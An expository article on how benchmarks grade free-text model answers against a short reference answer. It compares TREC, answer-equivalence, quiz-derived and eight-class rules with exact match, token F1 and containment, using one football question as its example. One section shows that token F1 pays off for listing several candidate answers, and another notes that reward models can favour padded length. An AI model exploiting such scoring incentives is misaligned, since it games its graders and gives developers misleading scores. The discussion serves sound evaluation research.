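# Grading free-text answers against a single reference: how extra content is penalised or missed

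## The grading task and why longer answers strain it

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions that every model answers under the same conditions, so that developers and outsiders can compare the results. Some benchmarks are multiple choice, and scoring them takes little more than comparing letters. Others let the model write freely, and a person or program has to decide whether the text is right. A common method is to store one short answer with each question and compare the text with it. This comparison is harder when the text contains the stored answer along with a lot of other content.

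The stored answer, called the reference answer or reference, is a name, date or brief phrase that the benchmark treats as correct. Papers also call it the gold answer or gold target. The response is the free text that the tested model produced. A grader is any procedure that takes the question, the reference and the response and returns either a verdict, usually "correct" or "incorrect", or a score between 0 and 1. It can be a few lines of code that compare strings, a person with written rules, or a second language model instructed to grade (an LLM judge). *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about the foundations of early reading, has three LLM judges, each from a different company, grade each short answer and takes the majority verdict. It also removes the tested model's preliminary reasoning from the text the judges read, because that reasoning could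 be far longer than the answer.

Grading an answer against a reference means judging the relation between two texts. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) defines correctness as the relation of a predicted answer to a gold answer under the same question. Facts about the world affect the grade only through the reference, and references have gaps. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) points out that a correct answer is scored as wrong if the reference list omits it. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* had this problem during development, when many models kept replying with a valid synonym that was missing from the list of expected answers.

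### Why the reference is short

Long responses can contain dozens of factual claims, and checking even one arbitrary claim can be hard. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper behind OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, avoid this problem by asking only questions that have a single, indisputable answer. Each question must make the scope of its answer clear. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" is not allowed because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both true, so the writer has to ask "which city" or "which company". The answer must not change over time, and the writer must link to a supporting web page. A second person then answers the question without seeing the first answer, and the question stays in the set only if the two answers agree.

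That last check depends on the answers being short. Two people who look up a name will usually write down the same one, but if they each wrote a paragraph, the wording would differ and somebody would have to decide which differences matter. A short reference is also easy to use, because each comparison involves little text and the same stored phrase can be reused for every model tested later.

The benchmark gives up the ability to check details beyond the answer itself. A reference that contains only a footballer's name, for example, does not include the minute of the goal or the result of the match, though a response may well mention both.

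### Why the responses are longer

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Searle distinguished real questions, which are requests for information, from exam questions, which are requests for the hearer to display knowledge. Benchmark questions are exam questions, but companies train chat models mostly to serve people who ask real ones, and those people often welcome a full sentence and a little context.

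The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, approves the reply "Paris is the capital of France" when a user asks for the capital of France. It counts a short paragraph about French history and culture that mentions Paris along the way as a violation. Where appropriate, the model should follow its direct answer with a rationale and relevant alternatives. The document asks for thorough and informative responses, but it also warns that redundant text wastes the user's time and the developer's money. A simple factual question should get a shorter reply, and the model should omit an inessential detail if it is uncertain about it. Bare output with no surrounding text is for programmatic use, where software reads the result, and the model should assume that it is talking to a person unless the developer indicates otherwise. A benchmark question with no format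 instructions therefore looks like chat, and even the approved reply about Paris is six words long, while the natural reference answer is one word.

Training can also make answers longer. Developers commonly collect people's choices between pairs of responses, fit a reward model that predicts those choices, and then train the chat model to write text that the reward model scores highly. Reward models often favour longer responses even when the added text has no substance. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that longer responses in the training data may also be more comprehensive, so the reward model learns to use length as a sign of comprehensiveness. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, mention another possible cause of long answers, which is that models sometimes write more when they are uncertain. However, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026),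 in *One Bias After Another*, report that several newer reward models penalise verbose responses, after their developers curated the training data to remove the old preference for length. Newer chat models are therefore not necessarily wordier than older ones.

Benchmark builders can also forbid the extra text. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares three kinds of prompts: those that demand only a final answer, those that let the model reason first and then mark its final answer, and those that leave the format open. Demanding only the answer leaves little text to confuse a grader, but it also prevents the model from reasoning in writing before it answers, and ordinary users seldom impose this format.

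### Names for the extra content

The direct answer is the part of a response that answers the question. The term was already used in the logic of questions, where Belnap and Steel describe a direct answer as something that "completely, but just completely, answers the question" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A direct answer can be wrong, such as "Sydney" in response to "What is the capital of Australia?"

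A side claim is a statement in a response that goes beyond the direct answer, and it can be true or false. Over-explanation is accurate content beyond what the question asked for. It may bore the reader, but it does not mislead. Borisov and colleagues measure surplus text by length alone. They define a minimal sufficient answer as the shortest response that raters still judge correct, clear and sufficient, and count how many characters a response has beyond that length (zero if it is no longer than the minimum). They deliberately keep this count separate from correctness, so a high count may come from true statements, false ones or politeness.

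Semantic overreach occurs when a response claims more than the reference or the facts support. I use the phrase as a descriptive label because researchers have not settled on a technical term. Yotkova and colleagues, who sort responses into eight classes, use "overinclusive-valid" for a correct answer with accurate additions and "overinclusive-invalid" for a correct answer with false or unsupported ones. They also describe "overgeneration" as a way an answer can fail, while Borisov and colleagues use nearly the same word for any unnecessary text, accurate or not. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026), which covers model-written explanations of people's sensor data, uses "epistemic overreach" for causes and levels of confidence that the data do not justify. Anyone comparing figures across papers therefore has to check what each paper counted.

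The phrase "the reference or the facts" in that definition covers two different standards. A true side claim goes beyond the reference but not the facts, while a false one usually goes beyond both. A grader who checks only against a short reference may not be able to tell them apart, because the reference supports neither.

Extra content can also appear in the direct answer rather than in side claims. A multi-candidate response gives several rival answers to the question and may or may not choose one.

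### Strict and lenient errors

A grader makes a strict error when it withholds credit from a correct response, and a lenient error when it gives credit to an incorrect one. Feng and colleagues measure strict error as the average amount by which scores on correct responses fall short of 1, and lenient error as the average score on incorrect responses.

Suppose careful human readers judge six of ten responses correct and four incorrect. A grader gives the six correct responses scores of 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The shortfalls from 1 add up to 1.5, so the strict error is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25. The same grader gives the four incorrect responses scores of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. These add up to 0.8, so the lenient error is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. For a grader that returns only 0 or 1, the strict error is the fraction of correct responses it rejects, and the lenient error is the fraction of incorrect responses it accepts.

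Strict and lenient errors are kept separate because simple agreement with human readers can make a useless grader look good. If 90 of 100 responses are correct, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the readers 90 times. Its strict error is 0 and its lenient error is 1. Feng and colleagues also report the average of the two, the balanced error, which is 0.5 both for this grader and for one that rejects everything.

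### One question and four responses

Among the examples in Wei and colleagues is a question about football. It asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference is "Wout Weghorst". The restriction to open play matters, because the match ended in a penalty shoot-out in which other Dutch players scored too. Consider four responses:

- (A) "Wout Weghorst"
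- (B) "Wout Weghorst scored twice, and Argentina then won on penalties"
- (C) "Wout Weghorst scored twice, and the Netherlands then won on penalties"
- (D) "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst"

A and D are sample responses from the paper. B and C are variations on a third sample, which adds the minutes in which Weghorst scored.

The facts are easy to establish. According to the BBC's *Argentina beat the Netherlands in penalty shootout to reach semi-finals* (2022), Weghorst came on as a substitute and scored twice in a 2–2 draw, and Argentina won the shoot-out, in which their goalkeeper saved van Dijk's kick. (Weghorst's second goal followed a free kick, so a pedant might not call it open play. His first was a header from a cross, which is enough for the reference to stand.)

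A careful reader would accept both A and B. A gives the direct answer and nothing more. B adds the number of goals and the result of the shoot-out, but both are true, so this is over-explanation at worst. D is wrong, even though it includes the right name. The question asks for one player, and D names two, one of whom did not score. Read literally, the "and" means that both men did. A more generous reader might take D as a hedge between two candidates, but D still doesn't settle on one, and someone who did not already know the answer could not tell which name was right.

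C is the disputed case because it gives the same correct direct answer as B, but its last side claim is false. One reader will say that the question asked only for the goalscorer, that C names him, and that the grade shouldn't also depend on who won. Another will say that C is a single sentence, offered as fact, which would leave its reader believing that the wrong team reached the semi-final. Both readers are being careful, but they disagree about whether the verdict should measure if the model knew the answer or if a person could rely on what it wrote.

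The reference, "Wout Weghorst", is compatible with both a Dutch win and an Argentine one, so a grader needs outside knowledge to notice the mistake in C. Length doesn't reveal the mistake either. With A as the minimal sufficient answer, the character count of Borisov and colleagues puts B 50 characters over and C 56, and they differ only because "the Netherlands" is a longer name than "Argentina". D, which is plainly wrong, is only 20 over.

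The dispute over C also affects graders' measured error rates. Suppose one grader accepts A, B and C but rejects D. If C counts as correct, this grader has made no errors. If C counts as incorrect, it has accepted one of two incorrect responses, so its lenient error is 0.5. A second grader accepts A and B but rejects C and D. It has made no errors if C counts as incorrect, but if C counts as correct, it has rejected one of three correct responses, so its strict error is one third.

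## What a correct answer may add: competing rules

Whether response C is correct depends on the grader's definition of "correct", and published definitions disagree. Under some, even response B can lose credit, although its additions are all true. Researchers had to set rules for surplus text about two decades before chat models became common, because the systems of the time also returned a lot of it.

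### An answer and nothing else

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a workshop series of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, opened a question-answering track in 1999. Teams built systems to find the answers to a list of factual questions in a large collection of news articles. For the first three years, a system could return a snippet of text, and human assessors accepted it if it contained an answer. *Evaluating the Evaluation* (Voorhees, 2003) lists snippets that assessors accepted as correct for a question about which US river is nicknamed Big Muddy. One was "the Mississippi", and another was a jumble of fragments that also mentioned Mud Island and Memphis.

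In 2002 the organisers tightened the rule. According to Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*, each string now had to be "nothing more or less than an answer". Assessors chose one of four verdicts:

- Wrong: the string has no correct answer in it, or does not respond to the question.
- Not supported: the string contains a correct answer, but the article that the system cited does not back it up.
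- Not exact: the string contains a correct answer and the article backs it up, but the string also contains other text or lacks part of the answer.
- Right: the string is exactly a correct answer, and the article backs it up.

Only responses judged "right" earned credit, so an inexact response scored the same as a wrong one, even though the assessor had found the answer in it. The "not exact" verdict covers both surplus and missing text, so a count of inexact responses doesn't show how many contained too much text.

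The guidelines allowed some redundant words. Assessors were to accept "Mississippi river" as exact, although every correct answer to that question is a river. But they were to mark a response as inexact if it included a justification with the correct answer, which many readers would welcome.

Assessors found it hard to agree on exactness, which Voorhees calls "essentially a personal opinion". Three assessors independently judged each of 15,948 responses. For 3,725 responses, at least one assessor gave a verdict other than "wrong", and the three disagreed about roughly half of these (1,886). A third of the disagreements were between "right" and "not exact". When the question was who Tom Cruise was married to, for example, some assessors accepted "actress Nicole Kidman" and others marked it inexact.

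The strict rule had a purpose at TREC, where systems mostly cut their answers out of articles. The extra text was often just whatever stood next to the answer, so a system that returned it had not shown that it could identify where the answer began and ended. This reasoning applies less well to a chat model. A model that writes "Wout Weghorst scored twice" has clearly picked out the name.

### An answer that improves on the reference

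Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, were more worried about good answers that lose credit. They worked with SQuAD, a reading test in which each answer is a stretch of the Wikipedia passage supplied with the question. One question asks why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species. The reference is "location", while the response explains that Warsaw lies where several large floral regions meet. The response is more useful than the reference, but if the two were swapped, "location" would be a poor response because it would omit the explanation.

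For this reason their relation, which they call answer equivalence, runs in one direction only. A response can stand in for the reference if it meets two conditions, both of which depend on the question and the passage:

- It contains all the relevant information in the reference, and possibly more.
- It adds nothing misleading, and no excessive amount of superfluous information.

Raters saw the question, the passage, the reference and the response, and answered up to four yes/no questions:

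1. Is the response a completely different answer?
2. Would the response tell the person asking at least as much as the reference does, without dropping anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous?
3. Does the response remove important information?
4. Does the response add "misleading or excessive superfluous information"?

A response counted as equivalent only if the rater answered no to question 1 and yes to question 2. A yes to either question ended the rating. If the rater answered no to both, the response had failed, and questions 3 and 4 recorded what was wrong with it.

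The wording is slightly inconsistent. The definition and question 4 rule out *excessive* superfluous information, which suggests that a little is fine, but question 2, which decides the verdict, omits the word "excessive". If a rater thinks the shoot-out result in B is superfluous but not excessive, they could answer no to questions 2, 3 and 4, and B would fail with no recorded reason.

The raters did accept added detail that bore on the question. When asked which acquired condition results in immunodeficiency, one system responded "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication". The raters accepted this, although the reference was only "HIV/AIDS". Like D, this response gives two answers, but both are true. Under this definition, D fails because one of its names is wrong, rather than because it gives two.

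Where several raters judged the same response, they all agreed in more than 88% of cases. The comparison with TREC, where agreement looks much lower, is rough because TREC assessors had four verdicts to choose from and the figure of one half leaves out the responses that all three found wrong. SQuAD raters also had the passage that the systems had copied their answers from, so additions were unlikely to be invented and raters could check them. A grader who has only the words "Wout Weghorst" can't check additions this way, and so can't apply the rule against misleading ones to C.

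### Rules from quiz competitions

Quiz moderators also have to decide how to treat extra words, often within a few seconds. Under the National Academic Quiz Tournaments (NAQT) *Gameplay Rules* (2025) for school and college matches, moderators judge only a player's first answer. Later words matter only if they make that answer more specific. "Nixon, Watergate" counts as "Nixon", but "Nixon, Fred" counts as Fred Nixon. Moderators do not penalise embellishment unless it makes the response wrong.

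NAQT's *Correctness Guidelines* (2025) apply the same principle to "blitzing", which means giving several related pieces of information at once. The moderator evaluates the first and ignores the rest, so a player gains nothing by listing candidates. NAQT's *Answer-Judging Guidelines*, for a version of the game in which players type, give the example "Edvard Grieg, Norway", which earns credit if the correct answer is Grieg but not if it is Norway. Some other quiz competitions are stricter and reject the whole answer if any surplus part of it is false.

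Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PEDANTS*, adapted an earlier edition of NAQT's guidelines for grading language models, along with rules from the game show *Jeopardy!* and from a research competition. They took 200 examples on which human raters and a trained classifier had disagreed, looked for quiz rules that explained the disagreements, and dropped whatever applied only to people speaking aloud. They ended up with seven rules:

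1. Aliases: a widely recognised alternative name is acceptable.
2. Numbers: dates, years and quantities must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation.
3. Less detail: a response may be less detailed than the reference if it keeps the essential information.
4. More detail: a response may add information that does not contradict the question or the initial answer.
5. Meaning: a large overlap in words is not enough, because the response must also be accurate in context.
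6. Irrelevant information: graders should reject any description that is irrelevant or inaccurate.
7. Other answers: a correct response may be missing from the reference list.

Rules 4 and 6 conflict if a grader takes them literally. Under rule 4, an addition fails only if it contradicts the question or the answer. The shoot-out result in B contradicts neither, so B passes. But the result is irrelevant to who scored in open play, so B fails under rule 6. C also passes under rule 4, because a Dutch win on penalties, though false, is compatible with Weghorst having scored. It fails under rule 6 for the same reason as B. The list doesn't specify which rule takes precedence.

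An earlier version of the rules, in *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), offers a way to reconcile rules 4 and 6. There, rule 6 is about a response that is itself irrelevant or inaccurate. The example asks which came first, the first Super Bowl or the formation of the Premier League, and the response picks the Premier League, which is a wrong answer with no extra content. If rule 6 covers the direct answer and rule 4 covers whatever comes with it, a grader can apply both, and B is correct. A worked example in *PEDANTS* fits this reading. The question asks for the capital of France, the response states that Paris is the largest city in France, and Li and colleagues reject it under rule 6 because it gives different information.

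That reading still doesn't settle C. The closest worked example concerns a quotation about the promised land. The reference is "Martin Luther King", and the response adds the name of a speech that the quotation does not come from. Li and colleagues reject the response even though it contains the correct name. However, the addition misdescribes the quotation in the question, so one could say that it contradicts the question, which rule 4 already forbids. The football question, by contrast, doesn't mention the shoot-out. D is easier because it resembles an example in which the reference is "beetle" and the response is "Beetle and Formicidae" (Formicidae are ants). Li and colleagues reject that response for its incorrect additional information.

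The accepted examples don't cover an answer like B either. "August 3, 2009" is correct where the reference is "2009", but the month and day only make the answer more precise, while the shoot-out result in B is a separate claim about something else. The verdict on B rests on the text of rule 4 and on a charitable reading of rule 6.

### Eight ordered classes

TREC, answer equivalence and the quiz rules all end in a decision to accept or reject. Yotkova and colleagues instead assign each response to one of eight classes and put the classes in order:

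exact ≈ equivalent ≈ alternative-correct ≥ overinclusive-valid > partial > overinclusive-invalid > invalid ≥ contradictory

The sign ≈ means "about as good as", and ≥ means "at least as good as". The table below gives the meaning of each class and the rank Yotkova and colleagues used in their calculations. The last three columns, one for each model, show how many responses human annotators put in each class.

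| Class | Meaning | Rank | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Identical to the reference | 6 | 111 | 84 | 48 |
| Equivalent | Same meaning in other words | 6 | 268 | 232 | 296 |
| Alternative-correct | A different answer that is also correct | 6 | 235 | 102 | 242 |
| Overinclusive-valid | Correct answer plus accurate additions | 5 | 213 | 114 | 225 |
| Partial | Only part of the required information | 4 | 37 | 251 | 73 |
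| Overinclusive-invalid | Correct answer plus false or unsupported additions | 2 | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Invalid | Wrong answer | 1 | 123 | 206 | 91 |
| Contradictory | Contradicts the reference or the question's premise | 0 | 6 | 3 | 8 |

Yotkova and colleagues say that earlier schemes did not explicitly separate correct answers with valid elaboration from correct answers with made-up content. Their scheme ranks partial answers below the first kind and above the second. If a question asks for three European cities, a response that gives only two ranks above one that gives three and adds a fourth in Asia, on the reasoning that missing information generally does less harm than false information.

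The formula leaves open whether accurate additions should lower the score, because ≥ allows a tie. However, the paper tests automatic metrics against ranks that place overinclusive-valid at 5 and the fully correct classes at 6. A metric that gives both groups the same average score counts as breaking this order, so in practice it has to make a small deduction for over-explanation.

Yotkova and colleagues call the ordering a design choice and say users can rearrange neighbouring classes, such as partial and overinclusive-valid, to suit an application. They argue that "there is no taxonomy-free notion of how correct an open-ended answer is". Human annotators checked which class a response belongs to, but nobody checked whether people prefer the classes in this order.

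#### How the labels came about

The main dataset has 8,827 examples, with questions from three multiple-choice tests that range from elementary school to undergraduate level. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote each response to fit an assigned class, which then served as the label. For an overinclusive-invalid response, the instructions were to keep the whole reference answer and add one short piece of false or unsupported information.

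Two human annotators relabelled 1,638 of these examples. Their agreement with the original labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Only one annotator looked at each example, so the paper has no measure of how often two people would agree on whether an addition is valid. Because the pipeline aimed for similar numbers of examples in every class, the main dataset can't be used to estimate how often models add false claims in normal use.

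#### How often the extras were false

The counts in the table come from a separate exercise in which Yotkova and colleagues asked each model 1,000 of the questions and the annotators classified the responses (the published counts add up to 999 per model). GPT-4o gave 213 correct answers with accurate additions and 6 with false or unsupported ones. The three models together gave 552 and 29, so about 95% of the overinclusive responses were accurate.

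On these questions, GPT-4o's score depends much more on how accurate additions are graded than on how false ones are. The three fully correct classes contain 614 of its 999 responses, or 61%. If over-explanation also counts as correct, the total rises to 827, or 83%. Accepting false additions too would add only 6 responses, or 0.6 percentage points.

This doesn't show that false side claims are rare in general. School questions mostly concern well-known facts, and a model that can answer one correctly can usually add something true about it. That is less likely with obscure questions, where a model might correctly name who scored in a football match but be unreliable on how the match ended.

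The instructions also lowered the numbers by asking the models for answers "free of elaboration" and no more than three sentences long. Over a fifth of GPT-4o's responses contained accurate additions anyway, but a model without such instructions would have had more room for errors. An annotator working alone may also have missed some false additions, especially plausible ones. Each response got a single label, and wrong answers with false additions were labelled invalid, so the 6 covers only false additions to correct answers.

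The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, so the figures don't describe current models either.

### The four responses under each rule

The table applies the rules to the four responses about Weghorst. It assumes that the grader knows how the match ended and, for TREC, that the system cited an article naming Weghorst as the scorer.

| Response | TREC 2002 | Answer equivalence | Seven rules | NAQT matches | Eight classes |
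|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the name alone | Right | Equivalent | Correct | Correct | Exact |
| B: true additions | Not exact | Probably equivalent | Correct if rule 6 covers only the direct answer | Correct | Overinclusive-valid |
| C: one false addition | Not exact | Not equivalent | Unsettled | Correct | Overinclusive-invalid |
| D: two names | Not exact or wrong | Not equivalent | Incorrect | Incorrect | Overinclusive-invalid |

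A TREC assessor rejects both B and C because they contain more than the answer, whether or not the rest is true. A quiz moderator accepts both because the name comes first and the rest doesn't change it.

D fails in a quiz match only because van Dijk comes first. If the response were "Wout Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk", the moderator would take the first name and ignore the second. That makes sense in a spoken game, where a player commits to an answer by saying it, but less sense for a written answer that joins the names with "and", because their order doesn't show which one the model preferred.

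Under the eight classes, C and D are both overinclusive-invalid. D fits the definition because it contains the correct name and an incorrect one, and the paper's own example of the class is a list of European cities that includes a non-European city. Yet a reader can tell who scored from C but not from D. Anyone counting false side claims would have to separate responses like C from responses like D by hand.

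### How much credit the additions deserve

Whether a correct answer with accurate additions should get no credit depends on what the test is for. "Wout Weghorst scored twice" fails if software will copy the response into a database field, or if the test is whether a system can find the boundaries of an answer, as at TREC. Most benchmark questions set no such requirement. If a question doesn't limit length, taking points off for a true sentence makes the score partly a measure of the model's style. Full credit avoids this but doesn't reward brevity.

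A small deduction is a compromise, but the ordering by Yotkova and colleagues doesn't specify its size, so someone has to choose it. GPT-4o had 213 responses in the overinclusive-valid class, so deducting 0.1 for each would lower its average score by about 2 percentage points, and deducting 0.5 would lower it by about 11. Additions could also earn points. Yotkova and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Yao and Barbosa that gives partial or bonus credit, depending on how large a step of inference separates the response from the reference.

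False side claims are harder to grade. One argument for giving C full credit is fairness to longer responses. The model that wrote A may also have named the Netherlands as the winner if it had written more. If the grader accepts A and rejects C, two models that would make the same mistake get different scores because one gave a longer answer. People who would reject C can reply that the scores should differ, because a model that leaves out uncertain claims is more useful than one that adds guesses. They can also argue that a benchmark that ignores false additions gives developers no reason to prevent them.

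Partial credit ranks C above a wrong name and below B. But a score of 0.5 could mean either a correct name with a false remark attached or half of a two-part answer, and a developer would fix these in different ways.

The alternative is to keep separate scores, one for whether the direct answer is correct and one or more for the quality of the rest. Borisov and colleagues, for example, count surplus characters separately from correctness. Yotkova and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Adlakha and colleagues, who treat correctness and faithfulness as distinct, and by Yona and colleagues, who evaluate accuracy and informativeness. Under this scheme, C would be recorded as correct on the scorer, with one false side claim. The two careful readers who disagreed about C could both accept that record, because they disagreed only about how to turn the facts into one verdict.

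Separate scores take more work, because the second one requires someone to check claims that the reference doesn't cover. They also require graders to distinguish the direct answer from the side claims, which is easy in C. D has no side claims, so its false name has to count against the direct answer, and a separate quality score doesn't help. The response about Martin Luther King is less clear, because a grader could treat the wrong speech as a false remark about a correct answer or as part of an answer that is wrong.

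## Matching words: exact match, token F1 and reference lists

Every rule in the previous section requires a grader to understand the response. The simplest automatic graders only compare its text with the reference. They take almost no compute, and anyone can check their scores by hand. None of them can tell a true addition from a false one, but they treat additions differently. Exact match rejects a response that contains anything extra, token F1 deducts for each extra word, and containment ignores extra words.

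### From text to score

Exact match and token F1 are the two scores that *SQuAD* (2016), the paper behind the reading test of that name, used to evaluate systems. Bulian and colleagues trace token F1 back further, to a system called Qanda that took part in TREC in 1999. Both scores start with normalisation, which removes differences that shouldn't matter. Hugging Face's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*, hosted by a company that distributes models and datasets, normalises a text in four steps:

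1. Change all letters to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation.
3. Delete the articles "a", "an" and "the".
4. Reduce each run of spaces to one space.

The steps are crude. Deleting punctuation turns "Napoleon's" into "napoleons", which no longer matches "napoleon", and deleting articles turns "Vitamin A" into "vitamin".

Write N(r) for the normalised response and N(a) for the normalised reference. The three scores are then:

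- Exact match = 1 if N(r) and N(a) are identical, otherwise 0.
- Token F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P (precision) is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in N(r), and R (recall) is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in N(a). If the texts share no words, the score is 0.
- Containment = 1 if N(a) appears in one piece somewhere in N(r), otherwise 0.

If a question has several references, the response is scored against each and keeps the highest score. Token F1 ignores word order and counts a repeated word as shared only as many times as it appears in both texts.

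Exact match is hard even for people. Each SQuAD question has at least three human answers, so *SQuAD* could score one person's answer against the others. People scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by token F1. Mismatches came mostly from inessential phrases, as when one person wrote "movement of the monsoon trough" and another wrote "monsoon trough", and seldom from disagreement about the answer itself.

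### What an added word costs

Suppose a reference of m words lies wholly inside a response of n words. The texts share m words, so precision is m/n and recall is m/m = 1. Therefore

F1 = 2 × (m/n) × 1 / (m/n + 1) = 2m / (m + n)

Making the response longer changes only n. Every added word except an article lowers the score, and a true word lowers it as much as a false one.

The score reaches 0.5 only if n is at most 3m, so a two-word name can sit in a response of up to six words, and a one-word answer in a response of up to three. "Paris is the capital of France", the reply that OpenAI's Model Spec approves, has five words after normalisation and scores 2 / (1 + 5) = 0.33. The long answer about Warsaw's flora, which improves on the reference "location", has an even lower F1, which Bulian and colleagues give as 0.14.

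The four responses about Weghorst score as follows:

| Response | Words after normalisation | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the name alone | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B: true additions | 10 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| C: one false addition | 10 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| D: two names | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Token F1 scores D, which is wrong, above B, which is correct. It also gives B and C the same score, although C gets the result of the match wrong. A threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to accept B also accepts D.

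If C counts as correct, exact match has a strict error of 0.67 on these four responses and a lenient error of 0. Containment has a strict error of 0 and a lenient error of 1. Token F1 falls between them, with a strict error of 0.44 and a lenient error of 0.50.

#### Why token F1 pays for hedging

D's good score follows from the formula. Suppose a model has k candidate answers, exactly one of which is right, and each is equally likely to be it. Each is m words long, and they have no words in common. If the model names one, it scores 1 with probability 1/k and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is 1/k. If it lists all k, the response has km words and always scores 2m / (m + km) = 2 / (k + 1). That is more than 1/k whenever there are at least two candidates. With two, listing both scores 0.67, while guessing one scores 0.5 on average.

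Joining words reduce the gain a little, but the incentive remains. This matters when developers use token F1 as a training reward. *GRASP* (2026), which trains a model to search for answers, scores only the last passage that the model marks as its answer, so that the model can't raise its F1 by producing many candidates. The rule does not affect a list inside that passage.

#### Partial scores that don't mean partly correct

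Bulian and colleagues compared token F1 with their raters' verdicts and found that it does not measure how correct a response is. At every level of F1 above zero, a sizeable share of the answers were equivalent to the reference, so a response with 0.6 is not twice as correct as one with 0.3. Some wrong answers also scored high. For a question about what people commonly believe about NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problem, the reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP". The response "P is not equal to NP" makes a different claim but scores 0.84.

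Using an F1 threshold to accept or reject answers works moderately well when responses are short. On SQuAD answers that had failed exact match, accepting every response with an F1 above 0.5 agreed with the raters 76% of the time, and a threshold tuned on other examples agreed 83% of the time. However, the systems that produced those answers copied phrases from a passage, so they had little opportunity to add a sentence of their own. On a wider range of answers, Yotkova and colleagues found that other word-overlap scores, borrowed from translation and summarisation, were close to chance at ranking a better answer above a worse one.

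### Where containment goes wrong

Containment solves the length problem by ignoring everything around the reference. A correct name scores 1 whether it appears at the start of a page of text or in a list of twenty names.

The plain version can also find the reference inside an unrelated word, such as "Iran" in "Tirana". *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) therefore requires the reference to appear as a complete word or phrase, and treats the plain version as too permissive to support its main claims.

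Matching whole words doesn't help when the response mentions the reference only to reject it. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of models' confidence in conversation, gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which passes a containment check if the reference is Edward Hopper. A language model read all the long answers from one of the tested models, and an automatic search checked the other models' answers for negations. Containment was still the study's main score, because the LLM judge tested as an alternative missed an accuracy standard set in advance.

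A common way to stop a model from passing by listing many guesses is to extract a single answer before matching. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to extract the answer, then looks for the reference only in that extract. However, the score then depends on what the extracting model selects, and anything it leaves out, including a false side claim, has no effect on the score.

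Containment can also reject correct answers, because the reference has to appear letter for letter. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) lists misses where the answer had a different grammatical ending, a date in another format, a number spelled out as a word, or a name transliterated differently into Cyrillic. Some researchers also accept a response that appears inside the reference. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) tested three versions of a small Llama model on 35,821 questions and found that average accuracy fell by between 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points without this reverse rule. The rule helps responses that are too short, such as "Weghorst" for "Wout Weghorst", and makes no difference to longer ones.

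### Twelve systems and a human check

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) measured how far word matching differs from human judgment. The systems it tested are now old, but the study dates from when question-answering research was moving from systems that return short phrases to models that write sentences.

They randomly sampled 301 questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark of factual questions, and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten looked up passages and returned short answers. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, which answered without looking anything up. The "zero-shot" version was given only the question, while the "few-shot" version was first given 64 examples of questions with short answers.

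Two of the paper's authors judged 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. They could not see where an answer came from or whether it was a reference, but they could use a search engine. They disagreed on 202 pairs (13.6%), which a third annotator settled.

The table shows five of the systems, with all figures in per cent.

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |
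| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 71.4 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 |

Zero-shot InstructGPT had the lowest exact match score, 40 points below R2-D2, yet human judges accepted the same proportion of both systems' answers. Giving InstructGPT 64 examples raised its exact match score by 21 points but its score from human judges by only 4, so most of the apparent improvement came from answering in the expected style.

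Kamalloo and colleagues then compared each grader's ranking of the 12 systems with the human ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 for no relation. Tau was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for token F1. Ignoring ties, 0.23 means exact match put only about six in ten pairs of systems in the same order as the human judges. Three graders designed to compare meaning did better. Tau was 0.70 for BEM, a trained classifier, 0.75 for a judge built on InstructGPT and 0.79 for one built on GPT-4.

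#### What exact match missed

Kamalloo and colleagues examined why exact match had rejected 493 answers that human judges accepted. About half (50.3%) had the same meaning as the reference in a different form. Another 20.6% answered questions with many possible answers, 15.0% were more or less specific than the reference, and about 14% involved ambiguous questions or wrong references.

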